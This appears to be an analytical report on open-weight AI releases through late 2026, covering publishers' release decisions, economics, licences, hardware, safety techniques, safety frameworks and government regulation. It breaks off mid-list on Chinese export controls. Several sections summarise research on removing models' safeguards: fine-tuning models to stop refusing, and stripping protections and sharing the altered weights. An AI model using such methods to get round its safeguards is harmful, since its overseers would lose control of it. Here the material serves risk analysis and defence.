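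Meta resumed publishing four months later, in August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark, and promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. In an essay the same day, Zuckerberg rejected the argument that AI's dangers justify leaving control of it in very few hands (Griffin and Wagner, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, 2026). Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). It gave the model extra safety training because outsiders can modify open weights, and said the model had passed its release criteria (Mint, *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*, 2026).

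Zuckerberg became more willing to publish models between July 2025 and August 2026, even though they became much more capable over that period. Growing fear of misuse would have made him less willing. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it wanted a political argument for government support.

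Meta could still take the second route. It keeps its stronger Muse Wonder models closed, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and check whether each release meets them. Blocking a model that Meta wanted to publish would be much better evidence of caution than Zuckerberg's written statements.

In September Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed "Muse" for several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies Muse as the company's personal AI agent. Delaying a consumer product differs from withholding weights, so it should not count as an example of the second route.

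### Moonshot publishes a weakened model

Moonshot has the strongest open-weight model, so its behaviour matters more than Meta's. Its decision to publish Kimi K3 in July is weak evidence of how cautious it would be with a more dangerous model, because K3 was far behind the frontier at hacking (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026).

By October Moonshot was more worried. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It had removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments, but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version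 without these measures. Nobody had independently verified the results.

In a narrow sense, Moonshot withheld a near-frontier model, the version that scored 90.5%, because of danger. Cottier considers only publishing or withholding a model, but Moonshot published a close substitute for the one it withheld. If other publishers do the same, fear of misuse could make open models worse at a few dangerous tasks without reducing how many are released.

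The filtering may not have reduced the danger much. Moonshot's own results, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduces in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, show an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scoring 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot also reports a score of 74.7% for K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, where in July K3 had scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The testing conditions may have differed, and CAISI attached a wide margin of error to its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability because it had used only this one benchmark. Still, the figures suggest that the model Moonshot published in November was about as good at attacking browsers as the best closed models of July.

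Moonshot kept its promise, since GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same benchmark. But that promise, like DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, does not restrict a publisher that stays behind the leaders. DeepSeek's policy is also too recent to have affected many releases.

### Refusals and delays, by reason

Other publishers have been more openly commercial. The French company Mistral became known for models that anyone could download, but in February 2024 it kept the weights of its new flagship, Mistral Large, private and sold access instead. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said commercial sales would pay for research. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Alibaba has published the weights of dozens of Qwen models but offered its 2025 flagships, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its cloud business.

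The table sorts the main refusals and delays by the reason the developer gave or, where it gave none, by the likeliest one.

| Reason | Developer and model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Held back the full weights for nine months |
| Danger, in part | EleutherAI (2022) | Did not build a model above 20 billion parameters |
| Danger | OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Postponed the release in July for more safety tests, then published in August |
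| Danger | Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (2026) | Delayed the launch by two weeks for safety testing |
| Danger | Moonshot, unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Published a filtered version instead |
| Money | Mistral, Mistral Large (2024) | Sold access and kept the weights |
| Money (inferred) | Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max (2025) | Sold access and kept the weights |
| Money (inferred) | Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Kept the first version closed and published a later version after six months |
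| Quality (press reports) | Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | Previewed the model and never published it |

So far, safety concerns have mostly delayed the publication of models, while commercial concerns have led companies to withhold them for longer. The table omits Amazon because it published Ergo, its first open-weight model, at launch in December 2026, and DeepSeek because it has regularly published its main models.

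The reasons companies give for withholding or delaying a model are only weak evidence of their motives. Calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its power and sounds better than admitting that the company wants to charge for it. But a publisher that delays a release for safety might give a technical reason instead, because admitting that its weights are dangerous may attract regulators or frighten investors.

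What the company gives up by a decision is a better guide. Moonshot gave up nearly ten percentage points on its own hacking test, though few ordinary customers would miss them. Z.ai gave up two weeks in a market where a lead can last only a few months. OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss is harder to interpret. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* notes that OpenAI announced the delay on 12 July 2025, the day after Moonshot published Kimi K2. OpenAI may have wanted more safety tests, as it said, but it also had a new reason to improve gpt-oss before anyone could compare it with K2.

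The record is also too short to show that publishers will never refuse to release a model. In 2026 they released at least nine models close enough to the frontier to matter here: Kimi K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4.1 Flash, Muse Spark Open and Ergo. If each decision had been independent, with the same chance of refusal, that chance could have been as high as 28% and still be compatible with nine releases in a row at the 95% level. The chance could also rise quickly as models improve.

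### Who pays for free models

Most open publishers can afford a training run only because they have another source of money. Meta pays with its advertising revenue. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that advertising revenue gives Meta and Google an advantage over labs that depend on subscriptions and API sales. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Moonshot and Z.ai rely heavily on investors.

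Amazon has cloud services and chips to sell. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chip division, said the company saw "a miss in the market" because no American company of its standing offered an open-weight model, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Anyone can download Amazon's model, Ergo, but Amazon also runs it on its own Trainium chips and sells access at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon plans to keep training larger models.

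Publishers' revenue from open models doesn't match the models' popularity. In August 2026, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. But open models are much cheaper than closed ones. Mozilla describes one that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index for 30% of the price.

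If open and closed models each handled half of all tokens, and open models cost 30% as much per token, closed models would bring in 77% of the revenue and open models 23%. If other companies hosted half of the open traffic, the publishers would receive less than 12% of the total. They would have to pay for their next training run out of that, while a closed developer keeps everything its customers pay.

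Interconnects wrote in April that the supply of open models is "fully dictated by economics", however many people want them. At that time, economic limits had not yet stopped open developers from building larger models. Since then, publishers have both raised and lowered prices. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third lower than K3, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

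Stock-market listings could add to the pressure. Bloomberg reported in October that investors had valued Moonshot at about $50 billion and that it was aiming to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). To earn even 4% a year on that valuation, Moonshot would need annual profits of $2 billion. Shareholders may well ask why it gives its main product to competitors. But a listing need not end open releases, since Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after listing its shares.

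Meta's finances have also changed since 2024, when Zuckerberg could say that selling access to models was not its business. Meta now sells access to Muse Spark, and he has criticized the "very high margins" in other labs' prices. Meta can still afford to publish, but every good open model it releases now competes with a product it sells.

### Delays and restrictive licences

Publishers can protect some of that income without closing their models, for example by selling a model for a while before releasing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July and published the weights about ten days later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions work with hosting companies and software maintainers to ensure a reliable launch. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

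Those 12 days were nearly a fifth of the 64-day lag that Raschka measured at K3.1 Pro's release. Paying customers had the same model when it was only 52 days behind. Each extra day of exclusive sales adds a day to the lag. If Moonshot waited six months, the best downloadable model would fall much further behind, even though Moonshot itself could stay as close to the frontier as before. Neither of Cottier's two reasons would explain the longer lag.

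The other method is a licence that charges the largest commercial users. Moonshot's conditions have become stricter. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large businesses display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A year later, the K3 licence kept a similar rule and added a requirement that any company selling access to models get a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates make more than $20 million a year (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*). K3.1 Pro has the same conditions.

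Meta adopted a similar rule for Muse Spark Open. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* says the rule applies to companies that offer access to the model and make more than $20 million in any 12 months, but other accounts of the licence put the limit at $20 million a month. DeepSeek uses permissive licences with no revenue limit. Amazon's licence allows commercial use, subject to a list of acceptable uses.

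These conditions mainly affect cloud companies, which would otherwise earn money from a model they did not pay to train. The conditions do little to slow the spread of capabilities, because small firms and researchers can still download the weights, and criminals will ignore the licence. Licence income may help keep open replication going if it is large enough to give publishers a reason not to close their models completely.

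### How few suppliers there are

By December 2026, three Chinese developers (Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek) and two American ones (Meta and Amazon) had recently published models roughly within eight months of the closed frontier by at least one measure. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could match these releases immediately, but keep their best models closed.

The supply of open weights close to the frontier is even more concentrated, and for some kinds of work it all came from one company. In Moonshot's comparison, its K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a difficult test of work in a computer terminal, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 42.3% and GLM-5.3 scored 41.8%. Moonshot chose the tests, and DeepSeek did slightly better than Moonshot on one programming test, so Moonshot's lead may be smaller than it appears here.

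Raschka's figures for 3 December imply that losing Moonshot would have increased the lag from 93 days to at most 177, which was Ergo's lag. The increase would have been smaller if another Chinese model scored higher than Ergo. Without any Chinese publishers, the lag would have been 177 days, about half of Cottier's one-year limit.

The American alternative, Ergo, is very new, however. On 3 December it had been out for only two days, and it was 175 days behind at release. A week earlier, people without Chinese models would probably have relied on Muse Spark Open, which was seven or eight months behind by the earlier estimate. Before Meta returned in August, they would have had less to choose from.

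American publishers might also fall further behind than the estimated 175 days if the Chinese ones stopped releasing models. Moonshot published a 47-page technical report on K3 and some of the software it uses to run large models efficiently. Meta and Amazon can use such work in their own models, and would lose that help if Moonshot closed its models.

Ergo shows that a rich newcomer can catch up quickly. Amazon built it in about six months after reorganising its AI, chip and quantum computing teams, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. By Amazon's own figures, Ergo scored 74.2% on a programming test, compared with 77.9% for K3.1 Pro. This weakens Patel's argument that talent is the main obstacle to a strong American open model, although Amazon already had experienced researchers and its own chips.

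### Who can run the largest models

Far more people can download these models than can run them. A computer needs enough memory to hold all the weights, which is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each one. A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes. Rounding it to four bits reduces that to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. The table applies this calculation to the three models.

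| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What the developer says about hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 0.4 TB | Runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 0.55 TB | Amazon has not said what it needs |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | For K3, a model of the same size, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips |

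Even at four bits, K3.1 Pro's weights alone would fill 18 typical data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. Moonshot recommends 64 chips, which allows the model to serve many users efficiently. Muse Spark Open is much easier to run, but the two Mac Studios need up to 512 GB of memory each, far more than most home computers have.

People with less hardware have to use weaker models. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In its survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure as a difficulty with open models, more than named any other difficulty.

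Most users reach the largest open models through hosting companies such as Together AI and Baseten. These companies can watch for misuse and ban customers, which restores some of the supervision that publishers lose when they release the weights. But anyone with enough money can avoid this supervision by renting the chips directly. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. That is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for an organised criminal group.

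Smaller models can also gain some of the largest models' abilities by training on their outputs. Meta's licence explicitly allows developers to distil Muse Spark Open in this way, and anyone running an open model on their own machines can generate as many training examples as they can pay for. So a model too large for nearly everyone to run may still improve the models people use at home a few months later.

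## Whether powerful weights can be made safer to release

The second route rests on the assumption that a publisher must either release a dangerous model or withhold it. Moonshot tried another option with Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtering hacking material out of the training data and publishing the resulting model. If publishers can remove the dangerous capabilities and keep the rest, fear of misuse need not reduce open replication much. If they can't, a worried publisher can only delay releasing the weights, restrict access to them or keep them closed.

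### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the training data before training starts, so that the model learns little about it. This suits open weights because there is no separate safeguard for users to switch off. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main public experiment, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on ordinary text, and others on the same text without documents related to biological weapons.

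A program first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and passed without a second check. The rest went to a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples to separate worrying biology from ordinary biology. Because so few documents needed the second check, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of those in the main stage of training.

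In one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats, but about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models substantially resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless text did not bring any of the knowledge back.

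That much training took only 17 hours on two chips, so computing costs would not deter many attackers. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The research data they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous biology, came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its data sets and tests. Filtering should therefore hinder a lone amateur much more than a well-funded group with its own biologists.

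Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in this experiment. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats whether they need stricter filters as an open question. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. But people who can find such information could read it themselves, so the model adds less in that case. Another safeguard, added after training, blocked this use, but no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack.

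OpenAI had less success with filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology data sets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without these cuts to its biology data, and found no clear difference in biology. The two results may not conflict, since halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from.

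Open publishers that train on other models' answers would also have to filter those answers, which can contain knowledge the publishers have removed from their web text. For example, the American developer Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its first model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

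### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training text works on precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small part of that text. Filtering has worked badly on broad tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In two other studies, models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen the harmful material.

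Hacking depends on some specialist knowledge, but also on programming, which makes up a large part of the training data and which customers pay for. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem. OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss suggest that much of the skill is general. When Wallace and colleagues gave the model extra training on hacking puzzles, it improved only slightly. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking and came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Correcting these faults to improve a model as a programming assistant will probably also make it better at hacking.

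Moonshot's result fits this explanation. Its filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score on the company's own hacking test by less than ten percentage points, and the model was still good at hacking. A publisher can therefore argue more convincingly that a filtered model is safe in biology than that it is safe in hacking.

### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so researchers have tried to build deeper safeguards. In one approach, the developer simulates an attacker's further training and adjusts the model until that training no longer restores the dangerous ability. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that dangerous questions disrupt its internal processing.

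Inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them. One step can use many examples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Casper and colleagues clearly consider the original claims too optimistic. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, which few publishers would accept.

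These safeguards also have to stop the most skilled attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a professional team can remove the protections and upload the altered model for everyone else. A safeguard that stops 99 groups out of 100 fails if the remaining group shares its copy. Honest users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it to an ordinary task.

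A newer idea is to train a model so that chosen abilities sit in separate modules, which the publisher leaves out of the release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes related research on whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. Separating out hacking ability would remove much of the reason for the second route, but the evidence so far gives little ground for expecting this soon.

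Few publishers seem to have tried such methods by late 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the year's most downloaded open model families, each from a different organisation. Six publishers reported filtering their data for safety or similar work, and none reported training their models to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after tampering. Publishers may have done more than they documented.

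### OpenAI's worst-case study

If safeguards are unreliable, a publisher can test how dangerous the model would be without them. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, then used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

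| Area | Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's main tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Usually the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

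OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company assessed whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards a known biological threat. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

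The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same harmful training. But a small difference between models is not very reassuring if all of them are strong. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on a test of the practical knowledge behind biological threats.

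OpenAI's two questions can have opposite answers once rivals improve. Under the comparison with other open models, a publisher can release any model no more dangerous than the strongest of them, and that limit rises whenever a stronger one is released. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say publishers should also consider absolute risk.

The High threshold stays the same whatever competitors release. As a precaution, OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trail in biology by their usual four to ten months, they reached that level between November 2025 and May 2026. A publisher that kept to the fixed threshold could then release only models weaker than those its rivals had already published, while one that relied on the comparison could match them. The second route can work through such tests only if publishers respect the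 fixed threshold even after someone else has crossed it.

### A head start for defenders

AISI estimates that open models reach a given level of hacking ability about four to seven months after closed ones. During that time, defenders can use the closed model to search their own software for the flaws that an open model will later find. They then have to write fixes, test them and get them installed, which is often the slow part.

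The table assumes that defenders find all relevant flaws on the first day and then repair a constant share of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. The repair speeds are invented.

| Time needed to repair half the systems | Repaired after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| 12 months | 21% | 33% | 50% |
| 24 months | 11% | 18% | 29% |

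A head start of this length could help a lot with software that updates itself, but it would help much less with hospital equipment or factory controls that owners rarely update.

Defenders also need access to the closed model. The first selected users of Anthropic's Mythos had about four months to prepare before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos at hacking in Anthropic's test. Organisations that waited for the wider release of Mythos had about two months. Restricting a closed model keeps it from attackers, but it also gives defenders without early access less time to prepare.

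An open publisher can lengthen the head start by waiting. In the top row, 60% of systems are repaired after four months. Waiting two more weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, would raise that share to 65%, and waiting six more months instead would raise it to 90%. But if open models are already six months behind, another six months would bring the lag to Cottier's one-year limit. A long enough delay would therefore make release safer by causing part of the decline he predicted.

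Biology needs a different approach, because the defences can take years to build. Tse and colleagues mention having DNA suppliers check the sequences customers order. Governments and companies would have to put these checks in place across many countries. Delaying a release by a few months would help little, so publishers would have to rely more on filtering.

### Staged and gated release

A developer can use the delay before releasing weights to learn about its model. Z.ai says it first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still have decided to withhold them. Thinking Machines planned something similar for a smaller model, Inkling-Small, which it previewed in July, promising to release the weights after testing.

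A delay between launching a model and publishing its weights does not protect anyone if the publisher will release the weights regardless of what it learns in the meantime. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights a day ahead of schedule. The fixed date suggests that publication did not depend on what Moonshot might learn from customers in the 11 days after launch.

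Publishers could also give the weights only to people they have checked. Özcan and colleagues expect that this may become necessary for some future models, with access limited to verified users and approved purposes. Universities and security companies with access to the weights would keep many of the benefits of having them. However, any recipient could leak the weights. If each of 100 recipients had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak would be about 10%. With 1,000 recipients, it would be about 63%.

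Technical restrictions could reduce that risk, but none is ready for a frontier model. A developer can keep part of the model on its own server, but this slows every answer, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. It can also make the model run only on secure chips, which many users would not have. Encryption that lets the model run without revealing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

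None of these arrangements produces an open-weight model. If publishers moved their best models to gated access for safety reasons, capabilities would still spread, but only to approved users. This would be a mild version of the second route.

### Publishers' safety frameworks

Until recently, critics could say that Chinese publishers had no public rules for release decisions. The essay *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* said that no leading Chinese AI company had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek had documented no safety testing before it released the weights of V3.2. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to three companies, including the open-weight publishers DeepSeek and Mistral.

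Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the publisher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after somebody removes the safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, restrict access, or offer an API while deciding |
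| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

The framework sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. It also accounts for society's defences, so a model that is too dangerous today could become safe to publish later. Unlike DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, it could in principle block the release of a model weaker than the best open-weight one. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review whether small increases in risk have added up over several releases.

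But the framework does not constrain Z.ai much yet. It recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which could favour a publisher that stays behind. It takes its red lines from a separate document and leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment" of several factors. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for releasing open models in tiers, calls for concrete, testable criteria. Z.ai's zones do not meet that standard because a developer could interpret them too freely. The framework also does not commit Z.ai to following it. Z.ai's restraint will be easier to judge when one of its models falls in the red zone and Moonshot or DeepSeek is about to publish a similar one.

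## Whether governments will restrict open releases

Z.ai could not ignore a Chinese law the way it can ignore its own framework. Cottier's two routes leave out government restrictions, which could stop publication even if open publishers kept up with the leaders and wanted to release everything. As of December 2026, companies can still legally publish model weights in the United States, the European Union and China. China matters most because most leading open models are Chinese, and it has also come closest to requiring every new release to pass a check.

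### The American ban that did not happen

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, let developers decide whether to release weights and told federal agencies to support open models. Its reason was partly geopolitical, in that open models could become global standards and the United States should want them to be American. The same reasoning counts against Chinese open models, and a year later officials were discussing how to restrict them.

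The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 intensified discussion of restrictions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, lists options that senior officials considered, including sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese publishers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, also a summary, says the White House preferred to ban particular models.

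Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but call prohibition the wrong response. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a product its maker can withdraw, but developers cannot withdraw an open model after it has demonstrably caused harm.

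The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Many of them sell chips, hosting or products built on open models. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, which signed the letter, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set a terrible precedent. Google is on the August list, and so is OpenAI, which signed late, but Anthropic is not.

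The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. OpenAI could sign the letter and still want its cheapest foreign competitors kept out, because the letter opposes prohibiting open weights in general and doesn't mention China.

The administration backed away from a ban and turned to making American models more competitive. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", but the question may not have been settled. Industry officials had not expected any hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit that month, so the timing of the visit partly explains the outcome. By mid-October the government had still not blacklisted Chinese publishers over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

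Blacklisting might not have achieved much. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025, restricting American exports to the company. Z.ai has since published its strongest models.

Officials have instead considered slower pressure. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, based on reporting by Axios, describes procurement rules, security warnings, and possible legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. In November, Reuters reported a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It would apply to Airbnb, for example, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), it was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

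### Open models escape American testing

The US government has also so far declined to examine open models before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which companies let the government test advanced models up to 30 days before launch. In August, officials told leading laboratories that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American open-weight models are also exempt, and that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities are covered. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources because the White House did not plan to publish the programme's framework.

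The exemption is odd on safety grounds because open releases, unlike closed ones, can't be undone. But the government has no way to make Moonshot submit a model, and testing only American open models would put Meta and Amazon at a disadvantage. Xinhua adds that officials might ask to review open models later if their capabilities increase sharply, so American publishers can't count on the exemption lasting.

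The US government has shown it can act quickly against American developers. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from a Shenzhen city agency, lists a June ban by the Commerce Department on foreigners using two AI models. Two weeks later, the bulletin listed the department's withdrawal of an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. Such an order can work on a closed model because its owner can cut off foreign customers and later restore their access, but an order on an open model would have to come before the release.

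In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

### European duties that grow with the model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not ban publishing model weights. It sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models and exempts publishers of open-source models from some of them. These publishers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

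This exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models trained with less. The publisher must then test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Publishing a model gives outsiders much of the information that the documentation would have provided, which is a reason to waive the paperwork. But it doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous, so the Act doesn't waive the safety duties. The Act's preamble also notes that a company may find it harder to comply after releasing a model openly.

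DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, was below the threshold. A model trained with two and a half times as much compute would reach it, so the strongest open models of late 2026 probably exceed it. Some would not qualify for the relief anyway. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model does not count as open source if its licence restricts users above a certain size or requires them to get a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark Open both have such conditions.

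Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

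For a company with annual revenue of $200 billion, the maximum fine would be $6 billion, so Meta and Amazon have good reason to comply. A Chinese start-up with little business in Europe has less to lose. A publisher can also try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe, as Meta did in 2025 when its Llama 4 licence denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. The weights remained available everywhere else, and Europeans willing to break the licence could still get them. The Act is therefore more likely to add testing and delay than to stop releases, unless the Commission decides that no open release of a given model can be safe enough.

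### China's new checkpoint

In July 2026, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. He then called for security and control, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Chinese policy routinely demands both, and Webster thinks Beijing had not decided how to balance them, although some observers took the speech as a commitment to open models. Earlier that month, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) had reported that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access.

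The limits took shape on 16 October, when two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, counts six that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. A model's weights would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

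- the developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
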